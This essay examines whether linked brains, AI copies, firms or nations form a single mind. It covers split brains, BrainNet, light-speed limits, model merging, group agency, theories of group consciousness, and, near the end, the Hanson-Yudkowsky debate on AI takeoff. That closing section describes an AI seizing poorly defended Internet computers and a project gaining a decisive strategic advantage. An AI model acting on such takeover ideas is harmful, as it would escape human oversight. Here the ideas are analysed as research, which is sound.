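Researchers still disagree about whether a split-brain patient has one mind or two. In the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), a simplified model of the brain splits into two conscious systems when the connections between its halves are cut. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) argues for one mind. A patient in its experiments failed to combine the two sides of the visual field automatically, but could do so deliberately and didn't notice the failure. There are few such patients, and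 surgeons cut different connections in different people, so results from one patient may not hold for others. De Haan and colleagues think the evidence can't settle the question and that the answer may lie between one and two.

This complicates the bandwidth rule, because it's unclear whether cutting 200 million fibers changed the number of minds, even though it clearly changed how much the two halves of the brain share.

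### The Hogan twins and BrainNet

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, share part of a skull. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the structures that relay most signals from the senses to the cortex. When doctors covered one girl's eyes and flashed a light into her sister's, they recorded a response in the visual area of the first girl's brain. Susan Dominus reported in The New York Times Magazine in 2011 that Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't. The family found this out when Tatiana tried to scrape ketchup off her own tongue while Krista was eating it.

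The twins also quarrel and have different temperaments. Dominus heard each of them say "I" but never "we". Tatiana apparently tasted the ketchup without sharing Krista's liking for it. Most of the evidence comes from relatives and visitors rather than controlled tests, but if it is roughly right, a link can carry a taste from one person to another without making them one person.

Engineers have made much weaker links between ordinary brains. Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019), in *BrainNet*, connected people in groups of three to play a game like Tetris. Each turn worked as follows:

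1. Two Senders saw a falling block and the gap it had to fill. The Receiver couldn't see the gap.
2. Each Sender looked at a light flickering 17 times a second to say "rotate" or at one flickering 15 times a second to say "don't". Electrodes on the scalp picked up the rhythm.
3. The Internet carried both answers to a magnetic coil at the back of the Receiver's head. For "rotate", a pulse made the Receiver see a flash of light. For "don't", there was no flash.
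4. The Receiver chose by looking at flickering lights in the same way. The Senders saw the choice and could send a correction.

Five groups played 16 turns each and got about 81% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The software also made one Sender in each group unreliable by reversing that person's answer in 10 of the 16 turns. The Receivers gradually learned to follow the other Sender.

The link could carry at most four bits per turn, one from each Sender in each of two rounds. Even if a turn had lasted only ten seconds, the rate would have been 0.4 bits per second, a hundredth of the rate of speech. Noise reduced this further. On a scale where 1 means the Receiver's choices perfectly matched a Sender's answers, the reliable Senders scored 0.336 and the unreliable ones 0.051.

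BrainNet was a technical achievement, but it provides little evidence about joining minds. The Receivers saw a flash and worked out what it meant, as they could have done with a lamp. Experiments on rats have come closer. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes one in which implanted electrodes recorded activity linked to short-term memory in rats trained on a task. Passing this activity to the brains of untrained rats improved their performance on the same task.

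A faster connection between brains might not help people much either. If deliberate human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second, a link between two people's deliberate thoughts would carry very little information. Engineers would have to connect the much busier activity underneath, but different brains store the same thing, such as the taste of ketchup, in different cells. Separate brains would also lack the Hogans' advantage of having developed while connected.

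### Why fast minds stay small

Engineers can raise bandwidth by adding cables, but they can't make a signal travel faster than light. In glass fiber, light covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, so it takes a tenth of a second to get halfway around the Earth. A person would barely notice that delay, but the prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment, who thinks a million times faster than we do, would experience it as about 28 hours.

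| Distance | Delay one way | How long it would seem to that mind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m, across a data center | 0.5 microseconds | Half a second |
| 50 km, across a large city | 0.25 milliseconds | 4 minutes |
| 5,000 km, across an ocean | 25 milliseconds | 7 hours |
| 20,000 km, halfway around the Earth | 0.1 seconds | 28 hours |

An answer takes twice as long. Two such minds on opposite sides of the planet would wait the equivalent of more than two days for each reply, like people who correspond by letter. That delay would prevent conversation even if every message contained a whole library. Today's AI models are far slower. One that writes 100 words a second is about 40 times as fast as a person talking, so a delay of a tenth of a second is equivalent to four seconds for a person.

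The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg worked out what this means for very large computers. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, used the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time per step),

which is the number of steps a system takes while a signal crosses it. A brain is about 0.1 meters across, its signals travel at about 100 meters per second, and a nerve cell needs about a thousandth of a second per step, so S is about 1. Computer chips of the time had an S of a hundredth or less. Sandberg put the Internet at about 3, close to a brain, but this assumes that its parts take only about a thousand steps per second. Chips take more like a billion, and by that measure the Internet's S is around 3 million.

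The human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second. From this, Sandberg estimated that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could span at most 30,000 kilometers before delays slowed it down. A mind a thousand times faster would have to fit within 30 kilometers, and one a million times faster within 30 meters. The fastest minds would therefore be about the size of a building, and the Earth could hold a great many of them. A planet-sized mind, however, would have to be slow. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (aleph.se), Sandberg estimated that the parts of an Earth-sized computer could synchronize only about 25 times per second.

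Heat creates a similar problem. Fast, dense computers are hard to cool, so the largest machines have to run slowly. In one of the post's examples, slowing the machine to 3% of its speed cuts its heat output a thousandfold, which lets the builders make it a thousand times wider. The region whose parts can keep in step grows only about 30-fold in width. The bigger machine does far more computing in total, but it contains about 30,000 times as many of these regions and is therefore less unified.

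Sandberg also gave the best argument that such a machine need not be many minds. The brain copes with delays by working in layers. Fast, low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower ones step in when necessary. People often believe they consciously did things that the lower levels did several hundred milliseconds earlier, yet the conscious mind still feels like a single mind. A much larger mind could have more layers, with a slow top level that was unaware of the delay.

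That might work, but the lower levels of a human brain can't do much by themselves. In a planet-sized mind, a single local part might be smarter than any person and have a day to think between messages. It would be like an overseas governor in the age of sail, acting on instructions that were months old. The delay gave all of those governors the chance to make their own policy, and not all of them stayed loyal.

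### What software can do and brains can't

The emperor's problem would be smaller if every governor were a copy of the emperor. Software makes this possible. Training an AI model produces a file of weights, the settings that determine how it responds, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run as many copies as they like. Genewein and colleagues point out that if effective compute grew ten-billion-fold in a decade, each copy running today could be replaced by more copies than there are people.

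The copies start out identical, but they are still separate. If one in Toronto reads a contract, the one in Nairobi doesn't learn its terms. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their smartest AIs, there would be "basically 10 minds". He was counting sets of values. If he had counted by what each copy knows at a given moment, he would have got several million.

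Copies can also pool what they learn, as they already do during training. Many copies of a model are trained on different texts, and each computes how its weights should change. The system averages these changes and applies the result to every copy. After each step the copies are identical again, and each has learned from all the texts. People can't combine what they learn this way. Pooling takes a lot of bandwidth, since a trillion weights of 16 bits each come to 16 trillion bits. One of those data-center cables could carry them in 40 seconds, but at the speed of speech it would take more than 12,000 years.

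Developers can merge models after training too. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2022 that averaging the weights of several image-recognition models could produce one better than any of them. This worked because all the models had started from the same trained model. Two networks trained from scratch usually store the same knowledge in different places, so averaging their weights usually produces a model that works badly. Even a successful merger combines only what is in the weights, so the new model has no record of the old models' conversations.

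Models can also exchange their internal states instead of text. A model that writes from a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces conveys at most about 17 bits with each one. A large model's internal state at that moment might be a list of 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, which is nearly 10,000 times as much data. Much of that detail is probably useless, and the receiver has to represent information in the same way. Copies of one model do so automatically, which is a big advantage over brains.

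### A company of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a Google in which all the workers and managers are AIs. It copies its best engineer a million times and replaces its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. These copies review every change to the code and answer every customer, so the whole company follows one vision. A central "mega-Sundar" sends out specialized copies and reabsorbs what they learn through summaries, internal states or direct changes to its weights. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", but he is only 25% sure that AI firms will work roughly like this.

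Patel's firm would certainly be a group agent, and much more unified than any company today. It is less clear whether mega-Sundar could take in everything its copies learn. If a million copies each sent in one 500-word page a day, it would receive 500 million words daily, probably far more than any current model can consider at once. Mega-Sundar would have to divide the reading among more copies and rely on their summaries, much as Pichai does now. Writing the lessons into the weights would avoid the summaries, but the lessons can conflict. A copy that has spent a month with angry customers may decide that a product should be dropped, while the copy that designed it decides that it needs another year. Averaging the two would give the product about six more months, which might satisfy neither copy.

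Patel thinks more communication isn't always better. In a footnote, he suggests that AI firms may want to keep using something like words, because putting a thought into a few symbols forces the sender to work out what matters. If he is right, a firm that could connect its minds completely might have good reasons not to.

He also asks why there would be more than one company. Firms grow when it is cheaper to do things internally than to buy them from outside, and copies that understand each other perfectly would make internal work very cheap. But a firm's plans need an outside test, which profits and losses now provide, and that test may become less reliable if the firm grows too large. So he expects much bigger firms but not necessarily a single one. He also expects worse conflict between shareholders and the chief executive, because an AI chief executive would know everything about the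 firm while shareholders would know about as little as they do today.

### The same answer from many models

Models from different companies may already be more alike than their owners intended. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, where 1 means identical. Random pairs of answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

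Two models from different companies, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, both began part of a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, nearly all of them seemed to describe time as either a river or a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that the similarity scores exaggerate the effect. Answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a style, which makes them similar even if the ideas differ. A metaphor about a river and one about a thief might easily score 0.7. Among the original answers, pairs with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average between models. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in the original study, which used a setting meant to increase variety. The effect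 was therefore real, but smaller than the scores suggested.

They also found that 90% of answers from 43 of the original models compared time to a river, and only about 3% compared it to weaving. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Asking a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés made the answers more varied by most measures, but didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas.

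Neither study has a proper human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so perhaps 90% of people would also give that answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Even if the models are as alike as Jiang and colleagues believe, they are not one mind. Each wrote about the river without communicating with the others. Their answers probably match because they were trained on much of the same text, and perhaps on each other's output. The Hogan twins are the opposite case, since their brains are directly connected but they still disagree about whether they like ketchup.

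Because they are alike, copies of a mind can coordinate to some extent without communicating. Two copies on opposite sides of the Earth don't have to wait for a message if each can work out what the other will do. This works best in situations both could foresee, and less well as their experiences diverge.

A group whose members make the same mistakes is also less useful as a check on itself. Suppose three models each get 10% of questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement makes the wrong answers look more reliable than they are.

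## When a group counts as one agent or one conscious subject

A majority vote can go wrong even when no voter makes a mistake. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay damages. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if their negligence caused the harm and they had a duty of care toward the victim.

| | Caused the harm? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
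| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the court contradicts itself by accepting both conditions for liability and then finding the defendant not liable. Pettit (2003) calls the general problem the discursive dilemma in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. He and the philosopher Christian List built a theory of group agents on it.

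### What makes a group an agent

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, defines an agent functionally, as something that has beliefs about how things are and desires about how they should be, and can act on those desires in light of its beliefs. The shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket don't qualify. Neither do two people carrying a piano downstairs, because each can intend to move the piano without the pair having any beliefs of its own. A company can qualify. Economists' best theories of firms treat them as agents, and List argues that such agents are real because we should normally believe in the things our best theories describe. This argument is weak on its own, since economists also model a country's consumption as the choices of one average household, which nobody thinks exists.

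The discursive dilemma gives a better reason. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that a group's belief is only shorthand for what all or most of its members believe. On that view, the court believes a contradiction, and a group that acts on contradictory beliefs will struggle to carry out any plan. To remove the contradiction, the court has to adopt a view that most of its judges reject. It can let the votes on the two conditions decide the case and find the defendant liable against the opinion of two judges, or it can keep the verdict and deny that one of the conditions is met, though two judges believe it is.

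Pettit has a more extreme example. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a raise to pay for safety equipment. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can afford the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one. If the group bases its decision on those votes, it gives up the raise, although all three workers think it shouldn't.

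They could avoid this by voting only on the raise. That works for a single decision, but a group's later decisions also have to be consistent with its earlier ones. Suppose a political party votes in March not to increase taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September a majority also wants to spend more on everything else. The party's budget would then not add up, even though each member's own budget may. Pettit says the party would become a laughing-stock.

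List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a voting rule can't guarantee a group consistent answers to every question if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, counts all members equally, and settles each question by the same method, using only the votes on that question. Letting one member decide everything would keep the answers consistent, but the group's views would just be that member's. Requiring unanimity also keeps the group consistent but leaves many questions open. Pettit thinks that groups with a purpose usually let their past decisions settle some of the new ones.

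The problem isn't rare in theory. If three judges decided on the two conditions by tossing coins, the court would contradict itself in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9% of the time. For a very large court, the figure approaches 25%. Real people don't form opinions at random, and a group whose members mostly agree will contradict itself less often.

Critics doubt that any of this creates a new mind. The worker who doubts the equipment could save the raise by falsely voting that the danger is minor. The group would then officially believe this because of one member's tactics, and anyone who treated the group as a single thinker would miss the reason. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma that found no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, and concludes that the dilemma is about the design of institutions. That is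 a fair reason not to read too much into Pettit's title. But List's definition depends only on how a group works, and a well-designed institution can meet it.

### Teams of people and AI

A team of AI agents that votes on each question separately can contradict itself, even if each agent is consistent. Engineers could fix this by keeping a record of the team's decisions and making later answers fit it. The team would then be more of an agent, but harder to check. Tests of separate agents could miss the team's plan, just as someone who interviewed the three workers separately would find nobody in favor of giving up the raise.

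Using copies of one model doesn't remove the problem. Developers usually let a model choose its words partly at random, so even copies with the same information can vote differently. The copies would all vote alike only if the developers turned the randomness off, and then the group's views would be the same as each copy's.

The Internet as a whole has no way to settle on one set of beliefs. It contains almost every claim and its denial, and nothing requires one website to be consistent with another. If "waking up" means becoming an agent, the Internet would need something like a court or a board of directors to resolve these contradictions, which faster cables alone wouldn't provide.

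### Is the United States conscious?

A group agent needn't feel anything. List distinguishes awareness, which is having information and being able to use it, from experience, such as how a ripe tomato looks or how a headache feels. The FBI can be aware of a suspect's address, but this doesn't show that being the FBI feels like anything. In one study, people were much more willing to say that groups have intentions than that they have feelings. Another study suggests that this intuition partly depends on culture.

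Schwitzgebel (2014) argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that many philosophers have less justification than they think for the intuition that groups aren't conscious. Materialists believe that people are conscious because of how their matter is organized, not because they have an immaterial soul. Most materialists also accept that rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require much intelligence. And they would probably accept that aliens who talked and behaved like people were conscious, whatever the aliens were made of.

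Schwitzgebel then invents two kinds of alien. A "supersquid" has its brain spread over a thousand tentacles, which can detach and swim away while light signals keep them thinking together. An "anthead" looks like a woolly mammoth, but its head and hump contain ten million insects instead of nerve cells. The anthead loves Shakespeare, though none of its insects know who he was. If both aliens are conscious, a conscious being can have physically separate parts, and those parts can be animals.

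The United States is then hard to rule out as a conscious subject. It feeds its people, watches for asteroids, fights and makes peace with other countries, counts its population in a census and announces its opinions. Schwitzgebel thinks it responds to threats and opportunities at least as intelligently as a small mammal.

Schwitzgebel also compares the amount of communication in the United States with that in a brain. A brain has about 100 billion nerve cells with 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections. The country has about 300 million people with 100 million light-sensitive cells in each eye. If one three-hundredth of what those cells detect in one eye counts as communication between people, the total is also 100 trillion. This count is generous because it includes looking at a wall that somebody else painted. If deliberate human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second,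 all Americans together produce 3 billion bits per second, not much more than the highest estimate for the fibers joining the halves of one brain. Schwitzgebel could answer that a mouse has fewer than 100 million nerve cells, so the country doesn't have to match a human brain to be conscious.

David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the United States might not be conscious because its abilities come mostly from those of individual people and only slightly from the relations between them. Similarly, a mammoth steered by two intelligent pilots chatting in its hump probably wouldn't be a third conscious being. Schwitzgebel replied that specialized parts of the human brain also do much of its work and then share the results, and that 300 million people exchange far more information than two pilots do.

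### Kammerer's answer

The simplest way to rule out group consciousness is to say that a conscious being can't have conscious parts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed such a rule for pain, mainly to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single being that feels pain. But Ned Block pointed out that if you inhaled a tiny conscious creature that settled in your brain and did the work of one nerve cell, the rule would imply that you were no longer conscious, even though you would go on talking as before.

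Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, offered a narrower rule. Roughly, a group isn't conscious if it acts conscious only because some of its members consciously think about it. Soldiers, senators and taxpayers act on their ideas about the United States and what it should do. Without those ideas the country would stop behaving intelligently, so under this rule it isn't conscious. The insects in an anthead have no thoughts about the anthead, so the rule allows it to be conscious. The rule also allows you to be conscious after inhaling the creature, because an ordinary nerve cell could do the creature's job.

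Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, answered with a story about a man called Leo, who handles the video from a deep-sea trench for a group that is conscious:

1. On Monday Leo knows nothing about the group's consciousness, and the group sees the trench.
2. On Tuesday he learns about it but works as usual, and the group still sees.
3. On Wednesday he is depressed and keeps working only because he thinks the group would otherwise lose sight of the trench. His thought about the group is now necessary, so by Kammerer's rule the group's visual experience disappears.
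4. On Thursday he feels better, and the experience comes back.

The video was the same all week. Kammerer could say that Leo's thought was never necessary, since he did the same job on Monday without it. But the same argument might apply to the soldiers and senators, and then the rule would exclude almost nothing.

The story shows that Kammerer's wording needs work. His basic idea is more plausible, because it also explains why nobody thinks a car and its driver together have a separate mind. The driver's mind already accounts for everything clever that the car does. Schwitzgebel replies that the group explanation is sometimes simpler. For example, an army may have landed on a certain beach because it was the quickest way to the capital, and explaining the landing through every private's motives would take far longer.

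Kammerer accepts that people could belong to a conscious group without knowing it. Visitors to Heylighen and Bollen's word network clicked on related words without needing to think about the network. The rule therefore gives no reason to deny consciousness to a vast global brain of that kind, though it rules out consciousness in the United States, which has a flag and an anthem. It also doesn't apply to a team of AI agents if the agents themselves aren't conscious.

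Schwitzgebel isn't sure he has shown that the country is conscious. He may instead have shown that materialists need a better account of what consciousness requires. Schwitzgebel (2019) writes in *Flavors of Group Consciousness* that Pettit also accepts some kind of group consciousness but hopes for a mild kind that isn't too mysterious.

### A theory that allows only one level

Tononi's integrated information theory has a stricter rule. It gives every system a number called Φ (phi), which measures how much the system works as a whole. To calculate Φ, you find the cut through the system that least changes how its parts affect one another, and measure that change. Two computers that never exchange a signal have a joint Φ of zero, because separating them changes nothing.

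Under integrated information theory's exclusion rule, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ, the theory's measure of integration, is conscious. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, apply the rule to two people talking. The pair has some integration, but each brain has far more, so each person is conscious and the pair is not. By the same reasoning, the United States has no experience of its own beyond those of its citizens.

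Suppose each of two brains has a Φ of 100 and the pair, while talking, has a Φ of 1. (Nobody knows the real values, because the calculation would take far too long for anything the size of a brain.) Engineers then connect the brains and keep improving the link. There are two conscious people until the pair's Φ exceeds 100, when the pair becomes one conscious subject and neither person experiences anything separately. Vinge's idea about bandwidth lacked this threshold, which depends on integration rather than bits per second.

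Schwitzgebel finds it hard to believe that a group could suddenly replace its members as the conscious subject. He imagines an election so large and complicated that one more mailed ballot could make the electorate more integrated than a voter's brain. Every voter would then become unconscious, but none of them would behave any differently. Tononi replies that we shouldn't assume more conscious beings than we need. But his theory implies that a single light sensor has a trace of consciousness, so it is odd for him to be strict about groups.

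The theory derives the rule from the fact that each experience has definite borders. *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* doubts that the rule follows, and the doubt seems right. A person's experience may have definite borders even if a larger system containing that person has its own experience with different borders. *IIT’s Scientific Counter-Revolution* argues that the rule makes a system's consciousness depend on its surroundings, whereas the theory says that consciousness belongs to the system itself.

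The theory's implications for the Internet depend on whether the Internet includes its users. The machines alone probably have little integration, because engineers designed the network to keep working when parts of it fail, so cutting it in many places would make hardly any difference. Tononi and Koch also hold that ordinary digital computers would experience next to nothing, even while running a perfect simulation of a brain, though in 2012 Koch speculated that being the Internet might feel like something. If we count the users, their brains are far more integrated than the whole, so the users are conscious and the network isn't. If the network ever became more integrated than their brains, the global brain would become conscious at the moment its users stopped experiencing anything, which isn't the outcome Teilhard and Heylighen hoped for.

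List used this theory to conclude tentatively that group agents have no experiences. If so, a company can't suffer, which would help explain why dissolving one isn't like killing a person. Kramer (2021), in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, thinks List dismissed group experience too quickly, because a group could in principle become integrated enough to have it. List's conclusion also depends on the theory, which more than a hundred researchers called pseudoscience in a 2023 letter.

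### Theories that allow several levels

Functionalists think that a mental state is whatever plays the right role, just as anything that keeps time is a clock. On this view, a group and its members can both be conscious, and what they are made of doesn't matter. A perfect simulation of a brain would therefore be as conscious as the brain itself, whereas Tononi and Koch think it would have almost no consciousness.

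The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, which describes the role in more detail. Many specialized processes work in the brain at once without our noticing. They compete for a small shared space, and information from the process that gets in goes out to all the others. We are conscious of whatever is in that space. When you hear your name across a noisy room, for example, the information becomes available for speaking, remembering and deciding where to walk.

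A country has something like a single workspace on the day of a terrible attack, when nearly everyone learns the same news and changes their plans. On most days, thousands of messages go to different audiences, which looks more like many workspaces than one. A team of AI agents may fit better if each agent works on part of a problem, a coordinator picks the most useful result, and every agent reads it before continuing. If that arrangement is enough for consciousness, programmers can build a conscious system in an afternoon. Many people would conclude that the theory leaves something out. Its supporters developed it for brains, and most of them have never said how much of the brain's detail a team of programs would have to copy.

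Experiments haven't settled which theory is right. In 2025 *Nature* published a test on 256 people that supporters of both theories helped design. Each theory made some correct predictions but failed on others that its supporters considered important. Even if one theory had clearly won, it would have been tested only on human brains, and applying it to a country would require a further argument.

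### A single mind that is already many

*The Society of Mind* (Minsky, 1986) disputes the assumption made so far that a human mind is clearly one thing. Minsky suggests that when a child builds a tower of blocks, a part of the mind called Builder is in charge. Builder only switches on other parts, such as Add, which switches on Find, Get and Put, and so on down to processes too simple to understand anything. In his account, Builder knows how to make towers only when considered together with everything it controls.

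The parts of a child's mind don't always cooperate. The part called Wrecker drives the child to knock the tower down. If it conflicts for too long with the part that builds the tower, the part that drives play loses control, and the child goes off to eat. Someone watching from across the room would see one child change their mind.

If Minsky is right, whether a group is one agent or many depends partly on the level of description. An army is one agent to a historian explaining an invasion and thousands to a doctor treating the wounded, and both are right. A network of people and AI could be one agent when it sets prices and many when its members choose their friends. But describing a group as one agent isn't enough to make it one. Supermarket shoppers don't qualify, because they have no common plan and make no effort to stay consistent.

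Experience is harder to treat this way. If a hundred linked people have a headache, it matters whether there are a hundred pains, one pain or a hundred and one, and it seems strange that the number should depend on who is describing them. Minsky's theory is also about how a mind could come from mindless parts, so it leaves open whether people who already have minds can combine into another one.

Ordinary research can therefore answer part of the original question: whether a network keeps its commitments, corrects its contradictions and acts on views that its members don't hold. Whether it also has an experience of its own is a real question too, but no existing test could answer it. If the network said that it was conscious, that wouldn't settle the question, because its members would have taught it how to say so.

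### Should people merge?

Danaher and Petersen (2020) argue in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* that merging could be good for us. They use "hivemind" broadly for any group whose members form a further agent that matters morally, and narrowly for one in which the members have dissolved and no longer count separately. They say people can get closer to the narrow kind by sharing beliefs, goals and decisions, or by sharing experiences. Both kinds of sharing come in degrees, and a married couple already shares some beliefs, goals and decisions.

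Schwitzgebel's argument that the United States may be conscious is not a sign that most of us may already belong to a hivemind with shared experience, although it has been cited as one. If the United States is conscious, it has an experience in addition to those of its citizens, and the citizens still can't feel one another's headaches.

Danaher and Petersen begin by noting how much moral opinion has changed. Many Europeans of the late 1700s accepted slavery, so people today should be open to the idea that their own individualism is wrong. That is a reason to listen, but it applies equally to every unpopular proposal. The case for merging itself rests on four benefits:

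- Intimacy. Friends and lovers try to get past the barrier between them, and a direct link could remove it.
- Problem-solving. Modern science already depends on teams whose papers no single member fully understands.
- Impartiality. People who stop seeing themselves as separate may stop favoring themselves.
- Meaning. Many people find meaning in belonging to something larger, and a group can outlive its members.

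The argument about impartiality is weaker than it looks, because a hivemind that treats all its parts equally is only looking after itself, as a person does who looks after both hands. It could still be ruthless toward outsiders. The promise of a longer life is also doubtful. Danaher and Petersen point out that companies outlive their founders, but the founders still die. They later compare joining a narrow hivemind to voluntary euthanasia, because the separate self ends. They could reply, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, that a self is only a chain of connected memories and intentions, so there is no deep fact about whether it survives, though someone deciding whether to join may want a clearer answer.

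Defenders of the individual have answered Parfit. Christine Korsgaard argues that each of us has one body and must decide what to do with it, so we need to be a single agent whether or not there is a deep fact about the self. Tim Christie adds that human morality grew out of our physical separateness, and that the morality of a merged society would be so different that we can hardly imagine it. Danaher and Petersen reply that both arguments depend on present technology, and Korsgaard and Christie accept this. But this shows only that merging might become possible. If Christie is right about how different a merged society's morality would be, people who chose to merge would not know what they were choosing.

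Another objection is that states have sacrificed individuals to the collective. Danaher and Petersen answer that communist governments wanted equality rather than a group mind, and that those governments used force, which a hivemind should not use. Danaher and Petersen insist on consent, at least until the merger is far advanced, and recommend that people try a mild version before doing anything irreversible.

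Consent is a problem even when nobody is forced to join. Someone who joins a narrow hivemind cannot later decide to leave, because they no longer exist as a separate person. A milder link preserves the person but could transmit desires as well as thoughts, so a member who wanted to stay might not be able to tell whether the wish was their own. A trial would be more convincing if members had to disconnect for a few months before deciding whether to return.

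## One dominant mind or many: the arguments on each side

A single system could come to dominate the world without anybody merging with it if it improved so much faster than its rivals that they could no longer compete. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008. Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull far ahead of the rest. Hanson expected many systems to advance together, because each could buy or copy what the others had learned. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway increase in an AI's intelligence.

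### A company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to make other tools, and occasionally a set of tools improves unusually fast because each one helps improve the next. UberTool has found such a set. It plans to spend millions improving the tools, sell almost nothing in the meantime, and enter the market only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that substantially changed how fast the world economy grows.

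Engelbart had come closest to testing whether a small group could leave the rest of the world behind by improving its own tools. His team built computer tools meant to help it build better ones, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had traveled forward in time to see modern software. Building good tools also takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

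Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong precedent. He asked how Engelbart's case differed from cases where something had taken over the world, such as the arrival of human brains. Engelbart's mouse made his team a little faster, but the same brains still had to design the next tool, whereas an AI that improves itself is improving the designer of the next tool.

The human example doesn't fit Yudkowsky's prediction perfectly either. Humans took control of chimpanzees' future without ever having one mind or one ruler, and they still competed with each other. Yudkowsky could answer that humans have conflicting interests, whereas copies of one AI might not.

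Hanson then listed factors that determine how far a winner finishes ahead of its competitors. The gap grows when each win brings resources for the next round, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when rivals can see how the winner did it, use the same technical standards, or sell the winner its parts. He thought leaks of information explained much of history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, while farming and industry spread to many peoples because knowledge had become easier to copy. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added some of his own. For example, one AI might seize the poorly defended computers on the Internet and then defend them against other AIs. They therefore disagreed mainly about which factors would matter most.

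When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, the audience favored Yudkowsky 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson 33 to 32 afterward.

### Is there a secret to steal?

If intelligence comes from a few deep insights, the first team to find them could leap ahead. Hanson doubted that intelligence works this way, and compared minds to cities. Land around New York is very valuable because of how the city is organized, which nobody fully understands. In principle, somebody could discover the true theory of cities, build a perfect one, attract the world's money and use it to conquer everybody else. Nobody worries about this, because a good city depends on getting many details right. Hanson thought a good mind did too, and that useful details would spread from one AI project to another.

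Yudkowsky replied that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, so a few changes in design must have made an enormous difference. He also doubted that AI projects could trade mental parts, because one system can't simply install what another with a different design has learned.

Language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The models' basic design is simple and general, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But they work only because training fills that design with an immense amount of human knowledge, and Hanson had insisted that knowledge was most of what a mind needed. On trade, Yudkowsky was right that developers usually can't combine the insides of two separately trained models. They hardly need to, though, because the models exchange text, programs and proofs, and a developer can train one model on another's answers. Such copying takes time and loses some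 of the original's ability, so it narrows a lead without removing it.

### When a lead becomes decisive

Nick Bostrom popularized the word "singleton" and described how a single project could create one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead would let it take complete control of the world. Whether any project gets that advantage depends on how long the runaway lasts and how far behind the next project is. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States did, and the first American satellite went up about four months after the first Soviet one. From cases like these, Bostrom expected a gap of between a few months and a few years. With a gap that size, the leader will probably finish a week-long runaway before anyone else starts, but several projects will go through a twenty-year runaway together.

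The shape of the growth curve matters as well. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does six months later. If ability grows tenfold every year, the leader is always about 3.2 times as capable. With an S-curve the follower eventually catches up. But with the hyperbolic growth of the third savings account, the ratio is

(x + 6)/x,

where x is the number of months before the leader's formula reaches infinity. Five years before that date, the leader is only 1.1 times as capable as the follower. Six months before, it is twice as capable, and one week before, about 27 times. Real growth must leave the hyperbola at some point, and the leader's margin depends on when. The calculation also assumes that the follower gets no quicker at copying. Still, it shows that two projects can look almost equal for years and then separate within months.

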